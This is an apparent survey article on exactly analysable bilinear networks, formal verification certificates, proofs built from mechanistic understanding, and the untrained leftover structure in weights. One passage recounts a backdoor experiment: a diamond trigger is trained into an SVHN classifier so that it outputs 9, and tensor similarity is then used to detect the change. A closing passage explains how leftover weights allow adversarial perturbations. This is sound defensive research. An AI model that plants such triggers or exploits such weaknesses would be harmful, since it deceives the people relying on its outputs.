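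Transformers also need a replacement for softmax attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses bilinear attention, which multiplies two sets of relevance scores together. Each score is a product of two token vectors and so has degree 2, which gives the combined score degree 4. Multiplying it by the information taken from the earlier token raises the degree to 5. A block of bilinear attention followed by a bilinear MLP can reach degree 10, and twelve such blocks can reach degree 10¹².

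The polynomial computed by a deep bilinear network usually has too many terms to list. A polynomial of degree 8 in 256 variables has more than 500 trillion coefficients, although the layers that define it store far fewer weights. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, acknowledges that attempts to split a network into terms of different orders fail because the number of terms grows exponentially. Methods for these networks therefore have to compute summaries layer by layer, without writing out the polynomial. These summaries can be exact and still omit most of what a person would want to know about the mechanism.

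### Comparing two networks without running them

Tensor similarity, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced, is one such summary. It measures how alike two bilinear networks are, on a scale from −1 to 1, using only their weights. Comparing the weights directly fails because reordering a network's neurons changes its weight matrices without changing what it computes. Comparing outputs avoids that problem but covers only the inputs tested.

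The new measure equals an average over inputs, even though nobody has to sample any. For two networks A and B, it is

similarity = E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E[|A(x)|²] · E[|B(x)|²])

where E stands for the average over inputs x whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. Because the networks are polynomials, these averages follow from their coefficients by a formula. The method therefore runs without example inputs but does assume a distribution.

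The similarity between the functions x₁² − x₂² and x₁² shows how much the assumption matters. If both inputs are normal with mean 0 and x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, the similarity depends on the standard deviation of x₂.

| Standard deviation of x₂ | Similarity of x₁² − x₂² and x₁² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 3 | −0.23 |

Tensor similarity corresponds to the middle row. The paper's algorithm for stacked bilinear layers omits one group of terms from the average and compares the symmetric coefficients directly, which gives 0.71 in this example. That version treats all input directions alike, so it too involves a choice about which inputs matter. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge this choice in general terms, and their definition allows other weightings.

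If two networks have a score of exactly 1, they compute the same function on every input, up to a positive constant factor, because the normal distribution covers every region of the input space. Scores below 1 depend more on the choice of input distribution, since they measure how much the networks differ on average over inputs that may look nothing like real images or text.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked how well tensor similarity predicts the similarity of networks' outputs on other inputs. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine different distributions of numbers, and compared the two kinds of similarity on each. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, so it was almost never the second-highest and the networks learned never to choose it. The correlation there fell to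 0.61, because many of the weights no longer affected the result but still counted towards tensor similarity.

Counting unused weights can also be an advantage. In another experiment, the researchers trained a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN, then continued training after adding a trigger, a small black diamond, to the corner of some images and labelling those images as 9s. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then compared versions of the network saved during the two phases of training, before and after they added the trigger. The table shows the average similarity between versions from the same phase minus the average similarity between versions from different phases, so a larger number means a more visible change.

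| What they compared | Gap between phases |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity of the whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity of the output for "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Testing on images with the trigger worked best but required knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity revealed a change without that knowledge, and looking at each output separately pointed to the digit 9. But the method needs a saved version of the network from before the change, and it doesn't show what the trigger looks like.

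Tensor similarity also works on a small transformer with two layers, bilinear attention and no MLP layers, trained on ordinary text. It divided the training into distinct phases, while the other measures separated only the earliest versions of the model from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not identify which mechanisms had changed between the phases, and they say their experiments are better evidence that the measure can detect changes than that it can attribute them to particular components.

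### What exactness costs

Many current language models use SwiGLU, a layer that multiplies two linear functions of the input after passing one of them through a smooth gate. Removing the gate is a small change to the architecture and gives a bilinear layer. Its effect on performance varies. Pearce and colleagues found that a bilinear model needed about 6% more data than SwiGLU to reach the same loss, though the difference disappeared when both trained for the same time. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation*, found a larger gap on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, but almost none on children's stories.

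| Task | Bilinear | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN accuracy, one layer | 83.8% | 85.7% (ReLU) | Dooms and colleagues |
| SVHN accuracy, four layers | 86.5% | 88.0% (ReLU) | Dooms and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST accuracy | 84.6% | 86.8% (GELU) | Abohwo and Mosen |
| Stories, loss for equal data | 1.337 | 1.321 (SwiGLU) | Pearce and colleagues |
| Stories, loss for equal time | 1.337 | 1.336 (SwiGLU) | Pearce and colleagues |

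Abohwo and Mosen propose an activation function that closes most of the gap on Fashion-MNIST. On image tasks, the most important eigenvectors of a layer with this function have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. But the function is not a polynomial, so the eigenvectors no longer give the layer's output exactly.

In the largest of these tests, Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of MLP (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear), and measured how much training each needed to reach the same loss. Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear version needed about 4% more batches, and most of the increase came from the attention. Overall, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

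Several caveats apply to that estimate. Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, and smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small, did much worse with it. Bilinear attention can also represent fewer patterns of relevance between tokens. Riggs's models also normalize some of the vectors used in attention. Normalization is not a polynomial operation, so the exact analysis doesn't cover a small part of each model.

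Even a penalty of a few percent may keep developers from switching, and few researchers are working on the alternative. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), mentions only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse language models through this kind of structure. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that their method excludes most leading architectures, but argue that bilinear models would still be useful as test cases.

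Another possibility is to convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the gate from the MLP layers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained it for another 280 million tokens without the gate. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its gates, and the difference was still shrinking. Only the MLP layers became exactly readable, because the attention layers kept their softmax. The conversion also changed the weights, so an exact description of the converted layers may not be true of the original model.

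## What can be proved about behaviour on every input?

A certificate for a neural network is a proof, worked out from its weights, that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, in the network y = ReLU(x₁) + 100·ReLU(x₂ − 5), the second neuron stays off while x₂ is between 0 and 1. If both inputs lie in that range, y is at most 1, because the first term is at most 1 and the second is 0. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. It doesn't apply outside that range. If both inputs are 6, y is 106.

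### Choosing the set of inputs

Some properties hold for all real inputs, such as y never being negative. But people usually want a limit on an output, or a guarantee that a classifier's answer won't change. These properties rarely hold everywhere, because a network's outputs tend to grow without limit as its inputs grow. Even the exact error bounds for bilinear layers grow with the length of the input. A useful certificate therefore normally covers only a bounded or finite set of inputs, and the natural choice of set depends on the kind of input.

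For images, the usual input set is a box around one photograph, in which every pixel may change by up to a small amount ε. Almost every image in the box is the original photograph plus noise, and the same scene from another angle normally lies outside it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test problem with a more realistic set. Its designers placed a trained image generator in front of a digit classifier, so that a proof covers every slanted version of a digit that the generator can produce from a small range of settings. The proof uses only weights, but these include the weights of the generator, which learned from data what a slanted digit looks like.

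Text is different because there are only finitely many sequences of a given length. A vocabulary of 64 tokens gives about 17 million sequences of four tokens, and a vocabulary of 4,096 gives about 10³⁶ sequences of ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, run it on every sequence. To do better, a verifier needs a set of texts described by a compact rule, and a way to reason about the whole set at once.

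A layer in the middle of a network receives only activations that the earlier layers can produce, and the set of these activations usually has an irregular shape. Verifiers enclose this set in a larger, simpler shape, such as a box. Any property proved for the whole box also holds for the real activations. If the proof fails, the property may be violated only at points in the box that no input produces.

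### Bounds from intervals and slopes

The simplest automatic method is interval arithmetic. It starts with the lowest and highest values of each input and carries them through the network layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of every input that has a positive weight and the highest value of every input that has a negative weight. The opposite choices give the highest value. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the interval of its output.

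For the network above, with inputs from 0 to 1, this gives a range of 0 to 1 for y, which is exactly right. Intervals can be much too wide, however, when two neurons depend on the same input. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

where x is between 0 and 1. The output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU the range 0 to 1, so the lowest difference is 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1. To reach either extreme, x would have to be 0 and 1 at once. In a deep network this kind of error can enter at every layer, and later weights can magnify it.

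Another approach limits how fast the output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K·d. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the product of the weight matrices' largest stretching factors is a valid K. This bound holds for every pair of inputs, without restricting them to a box, but the guarantee weakens farther from an input whose output is known. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the first matrix turns x into (x, x), which stretches distances by √2, and the second matrix can stretch them by √2 again. The product gives K = 2, but the smallest valid K is 0 because the second matrix maps everything the first one produces to 0.

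*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* makes a similar criticism of Lipschitz bounds, which become more pessimistic with each layer. The bounds also measure distances between token vectors rather than differences between texts. Training a transformer to have a low Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, since it would prevent attention from focusing sharply on particular tokens.

Verifiers get tighter bounds by tracking how neurons depend on each other. One common tool is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre plus a multiple, between −1 and 1, of each of several fixed directions. If x is between 0 and 1, we can write it as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is between −1 and 1. Both ReLUs are on throughout this range, so both return 0.5 + 0.5e, and the difference is exactly 0.

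If x is between −1 and 1, the ReLUs switch on partway through the range. A zonotope can't represent the bend, so the method encloses it between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. It therefore treats each ReLU as 0.5x + 0.25, plus or minus an error of up to 0.25. The 0.5x terms cancel, but the method treats the two errors as independent, so it bounds the output between −0.5 and 0.5. Handling x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases removes this error too, since both ReLUs return x in the first case and 0 in the second.

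| Method | Range of y for x from 0 to 1 | Range of y for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz bound from the middle of the range | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Zonotope | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Zonotope, split at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Splitting into cases, and what it costs

Branch-and-bound verification applies the same idea to whole networks. The verifier first computes bounds for the full set of inputs. If they are too loose to prove the property, it either picks a ReLU that could be on or off and makes each possibility a separate case, or cuts the input box in two. It then computes new bounds for each case and keeps splitting the unproved ones until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

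A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network quickly confirms a counterexample, but a method that could always decide quickly whether one exists would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

One of the competition's test problems illustrates the difficulty by turning logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer. Solving a puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and the network receives one number between 0 and 1 for each value. When every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold. The second output is positive whenever some input is not exactly 0 or 1. Proving that no input brings the first output to 1 while keeping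 the second at or below 0 therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical networks can be easier. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, postpones splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that it can still have to check an exponential number of cases but has done well in practice. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so listing all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs would be impossible, but many of the ReLUs did not matter to the search. They used Reluplex to prove, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

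### How far verification has come

In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-placed tool, which researchers built with the coding agent Claude Code over two months, settled 3,108. The problems vary widely in size and in the inputs they cover.

| Network | Parameters | Set of inputs |
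|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits (2 to 6 dimensions) |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image |

The number of parameters is only part of the difficulty. VGG16 has more parameters than the smallest version of GPT-2, yet the vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalization with a simpler kind to make verification easier. A certificate for the control systems covers the entire range of allowed states, whereas most of the other problems concern a small region around an example.

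Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such image classifiers. The most successful correctly classified 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For 66.0% of those images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's correct answer would stay the same under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. Across the six networks, the tool failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

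A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the software that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they do not yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds. Many tools are also designed for exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round at every step, so a result with a very small margin may not apply to the network as it runs.

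No verifier yet handles a full language model, but researchers have begun to certify parts of one. For the first two layers of GPT-2, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) turns findings about attention on single inputs into guarantees for small neighbourhoods around those inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certify bounds on the largest gap between a layer and its interpretable substitute over a set of activations. They do this for sparse autoencoders and for transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLP layers.

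The gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and grew in later layers. Direct searches for bad cases also found larger gaps in later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind shrank its certified gap by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove that a feature would stay active when words were replaced by synonyms for only two or three of the 20 most active features. They think this may be due more to GPT-2 than to the autoencoder, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction 21% of the time.

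These certificates depend on data because the set of activations they cover is built from samples. Ideally, the researchers would calculate which activations every combination of synonyms could produce at each layer, but the resulting bounds are too loose to be useful. So they recorded the activations from sample paraphrases and used the smallest convex set that contains them. The bound holds everywhere in that set, but nobody has proved that every paraphrase produces activations inside it. For one layer of GPT-2, the set would have to be about five times larger before the certificates for separate layers could be combined into one for the whole model.

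### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

General-purpose verifiers don't need to know how a network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether knowing the mechanism makes a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer. Their theorems have the form

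average of f(l, M(t)) over D ≥ b

where D is a distribution over input sequences t and their correct answers l, M(t) is the model's output, and f scores the output. In the experiments, f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gives equal weight to all 64⁴ sequences. A program calculates b from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, whatever the weights are, b never exceeds the true average. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations that the program performs.

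Multiplying the weight matrices together revealed a simple mechanism. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used these facts to reduce the number of cases they had to check.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
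| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, separate worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. This means that to show the model handles a sequence correctly, the proof only has to check simpler sequences with the same largest number, the same final number and at most one other number from the original. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence. The advantage grows with input length. For inputs of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic method proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in less than two minutes.

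The sub-cubic proof uses more of the mechanism. The model's attention depends mainly on a number's size, so the proof groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the model's answer as wrong without checking it.

A proof sets unexplained parts to their worst values, whereas an ordinary ablation might replace them with zero or an average. Using the worst values can make the bound very loose. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of f + g, where f = a, g = −a and a is between 0 and 1. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives −1. Interval bounds on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) have the same error. Gross and colleagues reduce such errors by moving the part of g that depends only on a into f before taking the minimums. This doubles the accuracy that the sub-cubic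 method can prove (last two rows of the table).

Small errors with no known structure are harder to deal with. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and this product is very close to a simple pattern. If a proof simplifies each matrix separately, it must assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the product's error is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the accuracy bound trivial. Multiplying out the matrices avoids this but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that networks often contain noise that stays small for no reason that anyone could state briefly. They suggest that estimates of typical behaviour might work better there, though these give up the guarantee.

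Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds overall, even though they used more understanding of the model. Among the sub-cubic proofs, however, the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention scores matched the simple pattern more closely. This supports judging an explanation by how tight a bound it gives for a given proof length.

A bound of 95.3% means that the model is right on at least 95.3% of the 17 million sequences. It could be wrong on almost 800,000 others, and a user who supplied only those would have no guarantee. The bound depends on how the theorem's distribution weights the sequences, but if the program has shown that the model is correct on a particular sequence, that holds however often the sequence occurs. Gross and colleagues can therefore recalculate the bound for a different distribution. Their theorems also cover far more than the training data, which included less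 than 2.5% of the possible sequences.

### Using proofs to test explanations

A proof can also help decide between rival explanations. Researchers had proposed two mechanisms for small networks that learn to combine permutations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call them mutually inconsistent in *Evaluating Explanations*. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine the 120 permutations of five objects. They proposed a third explanation that accounts for the patterns behind both earlier ones. In this explanation, the neurons together produce a score for each candidate answer that depends only on how it differs from the correct answer, not on which two permutations the network received.

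The proof first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, a single run gives the margin by which this network prefers the right answer on all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones, and counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds that bound. A wrong explanation makes the difference larger and the guarantee weaker, but it can't make the guarantee false.

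The method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but proved nothing for about half. On inspection, many of the networks where it failed did not match the explanation; in some, for example, the set of neurons was incomplete. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network.

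A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation. Wu and colleagues don't treat a poor bound as strong evidence against one, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may loosen the bound. Experiments that intervene on a network can support a wrong explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated earlier interventions on a network that the older explanation could not fit, the results still supported that explanation.

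### Correct behaviour and unknown mechanisms

A certificate about outputs doesn't identify a mechanism, since two networks that compute the same function satisfy the same properties. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has the same certificates as a network whose weights are all zero, although only the first has two neurons that cancel. A branch-and-bound proof may have thousands of cases, each ending in an inequality, and an engineer who read them would not learn how the aircraft networks represent distance. Compact proofs do involve mechanisms, but people have to find them before constructing the proof.

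A certificate also does not show which inputs will occur. One group of problems in the 2026 competition uses small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each such question, the designers generated paraphrases, converted them into vectors and drew the smallest box that contained them. A verifier can prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, including at points that correspond to no sentence. But a new phrasing of the question may produce a vector outside the box.

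## Why do trained weights contain structure the data never uses?

Training adjusts a layer's weights only along the directions that the layer's inputs occupy. The weights start at random values, and the training examples don't change them along any other direction. Anyone who reads a trained network from its weights therefore finds these leftovers, which researchers sometimes call vestigial, mixed in with what the network learned.

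### Directions that get no gradient

Consider one layer, z = Wx. At each training step, an algorithm works out how quickly the loss would change with each entry of z. Call this list of rates δ. The weight in row i and column j multiplies xⱼ and adds the result to zᵢ, so the loss changes with that weight at the rate δᵢxⱼ. For the whole matrix, these rates form the outer product δxᵀ. The gradient G is the sum of these products over the training examples:

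G = Σ δxᵀ

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of G from W. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 for each of them, and

Gu = Σ δ(xᵀu) = 0

No training step changes Wu, so it keeps its random initial value. This holds for any loss and any later layers. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) makes the same point for least squares, including when gradient descent uses momentum. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) calls the directions that training doesn't change a "frozen subspace".

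A ReLU neuron can have many more frozen directions than its layer as a whole. Its δᵢ is zero whenever it is off, so only the examples that switch it on contribute to the gradient of its weights. If only 50 MNIST images ever switch a neuron on during training, at least 734 of its 784 input directions are frozen.

Suppose a model has two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that in training x₂ is always twice x₁ and the correct output is 5x₁. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the data perfectly. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent leaves 2w₁ − w₂ at its initial value.

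| Training method | Initial weights | Final weights | Output at (1, 2) | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (1, −1) | (2.2, 1.4) | 5 | 2.2 |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 | 1.67 |
| Adam | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 5 | 3 |

The four networks agree on all the training data but disagree at (1, 0). The exact result does not hold for Adam, a common optimizer for language models, because Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's own gradients. In this example, the division turns a gradient along (1, 2) into a step along (1, 1), which changes 2w₁ − w₂. The new value still gives no information about the data. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports that with adaptive methods the error outside the span of the data grows and then levels off. For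 AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that the solution depends on both the initialization and the step size.

The derivation has other limits. A hidden layer's inputs are activations, which change as earlier layers learn. A direction that is empty at the end of training may have been used near the start, so the weights along it may be left over from early training rather than initialization. A direction can also be missing from the training set but present in new data from the same source. *Minnorm training* (2018) reports that leftover weights in the frozen subspace harm generalization for this reason.

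Most importantly, real activations along little-used directions are usually small rather than zero. In linear regression, each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap between a weight and its best value by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate and s is the average squared input along that weight's direction. With η = 0.01 and s = 1, the gap nearly disappears within a thousand steps. With s = 0.0001, about 90% of it remains after 100,000 steps.

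### What weight decay removes

Many developers train with decoupled weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Nothing else changes the weights along a frozen direction, so after t steps Wu is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its initial value. At ηλ = 0.00003, about 74% is left after 10,000 steps, 5% after 100,000 and less than a trillionth after a million. Short training runs therefore leave most of the initial value of Wu in place.

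Decay also shrinks weights that the data use only slightly. In the regression example with s = 0.0001, the data pull the weight towards its best-fitting value at a rate of 0.000001 per step, while decay pulls it towards zero 30 times as fast. The weight therefore settles at about 3% of its best-fitting value.

Token embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each token, provide a clean test because a token's vector gets a gradient only when the token appears in the input. Adam's scaling doesn't change this, since a weight whose gradient has always been zero takes a step of zero. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the predicted shrinkage on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with public training text. They found 251 tokens with vectors shorter than 10⁻⁶, none of which occurred in a sample of 364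 million training tokens. All but one had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², and the training schedule predicts shrinkage to between about 2 and 5 × 10⁻¹² of the initial length. Tokens that did occur in the sample had lengths of 0.11 to 0.60.

Many models use one table both to look up input tokens and to score possible next tokens. The scoring step sends a gradient to every row, because softmax gives every token some probability. Among 101 such published models, Liu and colleagues found no near-zero vectors for tokens that can occur in text. They found such vectors in 67 of 190 models with separate tables. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that without weight decay on the input table, the vectors of unseen tokens stay at their initial values.

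### Activations that never occur

Some directions in a hidden layer are empty because no input can produce them. LayerNorm, a common normalization layer, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, so before any rescaling, the entries sum to zero and the vector has no component along (1, 1, …, 1). Similarly, an attention head with 64 dimensions can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional residual stream. Both facts follow from the architecture and the weights.

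Other directions are empty only because no ordinary input produces them. The corner pixels of MNIST images are blank, for example, but anyone can draw in a corner. Both cases occur among tokens. Land and Bartolo found more than 200 tokens in the vocabulary of OLMo, another language model, that its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) never outputs for any text. But any user can type "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-J that hardly ever occurred in that model's training. Inspecting the tokenizer is enough to identify tokens that no text can produce, but which of the remaining tokens are rare depends on what people write.

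In large language models, activations vary at least slightly along most directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, recorded 10 million activation vectors of each type in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the directions by how much the activations vary along them, then measured how many the model needs.

| Activations | Directions with over 1% of the largest spread | Directions needed to recover 99% of performance |
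|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 74.7% | 39.1% |
| MLP output | 100% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | 100% | 96.9% |

So attention layers write mostly to part of the residual stream, but the stream as a whole has no empty directions by this measure. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

Wider layers add many weakly used directions. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained models of 70 to 250 million parameters with MLP layers of eight different widths. A measure that counts weak directions grew almost in proportion to the width, while one dominated by the strongest directions grew by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.5 each time the width doubled.

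However, a model can still need directions that the data uses only weakly. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, compressed the residual streams of six language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models needed 70 to 90% of the dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Most of those dimensions were needed for rare tokens. In GPT-2, a typical common token needed 8 dimensions, while a typical rare one needed more than 128. Deleting weakly used directions would therefore damage a model's handling of unusual text first.

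### How much freedom the data leave

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a network degenerate when many settings of its weights implement the same function. Some of this freedom exists on every input. For example, only the product of an attention head's value and output matrices affects the result, so very different pairs of matrices are equivalent. The paper describes three further sources that depend on the data:

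- **Dependent activations.** If x₂ is always 2x₁, the combination 2x₁ − x₂ is always zero. Each neuron in the next layer can then give that combination any weight.
- **Dependent gradients.** If the later layers never respond to some direction in a layer's output, small changes to the weights that write along it have no effect. Large changes might.
- **Synchronized ReLUs.** If two neurons receive inputs p and q that always have the same sign, then ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) equals ReLU(p + q) on all the data, so one neuron can replace two. At p = 1 and q = −1, the two versions give 1 and 0.

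Real networks rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Bushnaq and colleagues count the parameters that matter at a chosen tolerance ε, based on how fast the volume of acceptable weight settings grows as ε increases. For example, if changing a single weight by w alters the outputs by 0.01w² + w⁴, the first term dominates when ε is far below 0.0001, and the weight counts as one parameter. When ε is far above 0.0001, the second term dominates and the weight counts as half a parameter. How to choose ε remains an open problem, though one suggestion is to use the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

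In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) measured such freedom in MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. They looked for changes to one layer that leave the outputs on 10,000 training images the same as long as no ReLU switches on or off. In the second and third layers of well-trained networks, these changes made up 16 to 64% of the directions in which the layer's weights could move. Dependent activations alone accounted for at most 7%. In the second layer, most of the freedom came from neurons that are on for only some of the images. The weights of these neurons are free to change along directions that those images lack. The same effect freezes extra directions during training.

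The amount of freedom varies greatly with the architecture. After long training, 6.7% of the second layer's weight directions were free at a width of 32, compared with 87.9% at a width of 256. At a width of 128, increasing the number of hidden layers from two to five reduced this share from 79.9% to zero. With GELU, which is never exactly flat, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found only approximate freedom. These percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for language models.

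### Can behaviour determine the weights?

Someone who knows the output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on every possible input can usually work out its weights. The output bends wherever a neuron switches on, which happens where w·x + b = 0. The position of the bend gives w and b up to a common factor, and the change in slope gives the neuron's effect on the output. The slopes elsewhere usually determine on which side of the bend the neuron is active.

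The order of the neurons always remains ambiguous, as does how each neuron's scale is split between its incoming and outgoing weights. The literature that Lanzillotta and Hofmann review fully describes which weights are equivalent for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and for typical three-layer ones with a bottleneck. Deeper ReLU networks can have additional ambiguities, but for some weight settings order and scale are the only ones.

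A dataset reveals much less, because it can locate a bend only if it has examples on both sides. In the network y = ReLU(x₁) + 100·ReLU(x₂ − 5), with x₂ between 0 and 1 in all the data, the threshold of 5 could be any number from 1 upwards and the 100 could be any number, without changing any output on the data. Other results in the same review give conditions under which outputs on a finite set of inputs do determine a deep ReLU network's weights up to scale, at least among nearby settings. The freedom that Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured shows that ordinary training images can fall far short of determining the weights. Behaviour on the data is thus compatible with many networks, and the weights show which one someone has.

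### When unused structure acts

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that small changes to an input can make leftover structure affect a network's output. Their proof covers a classifier with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with its output weights held fixed, on data that lie in a subspace of the input space. The components of the first-layer weights outside that subspace keep their random initial values. An attacker can add up these leftover components for all neurons that lower the output and subtract those for all neurons that raise it. Moving a positive example a short way in the resulting direction excites the neurons that lower the output without exciting those that raise it. This flips the classification, and the same change works on many inputs.

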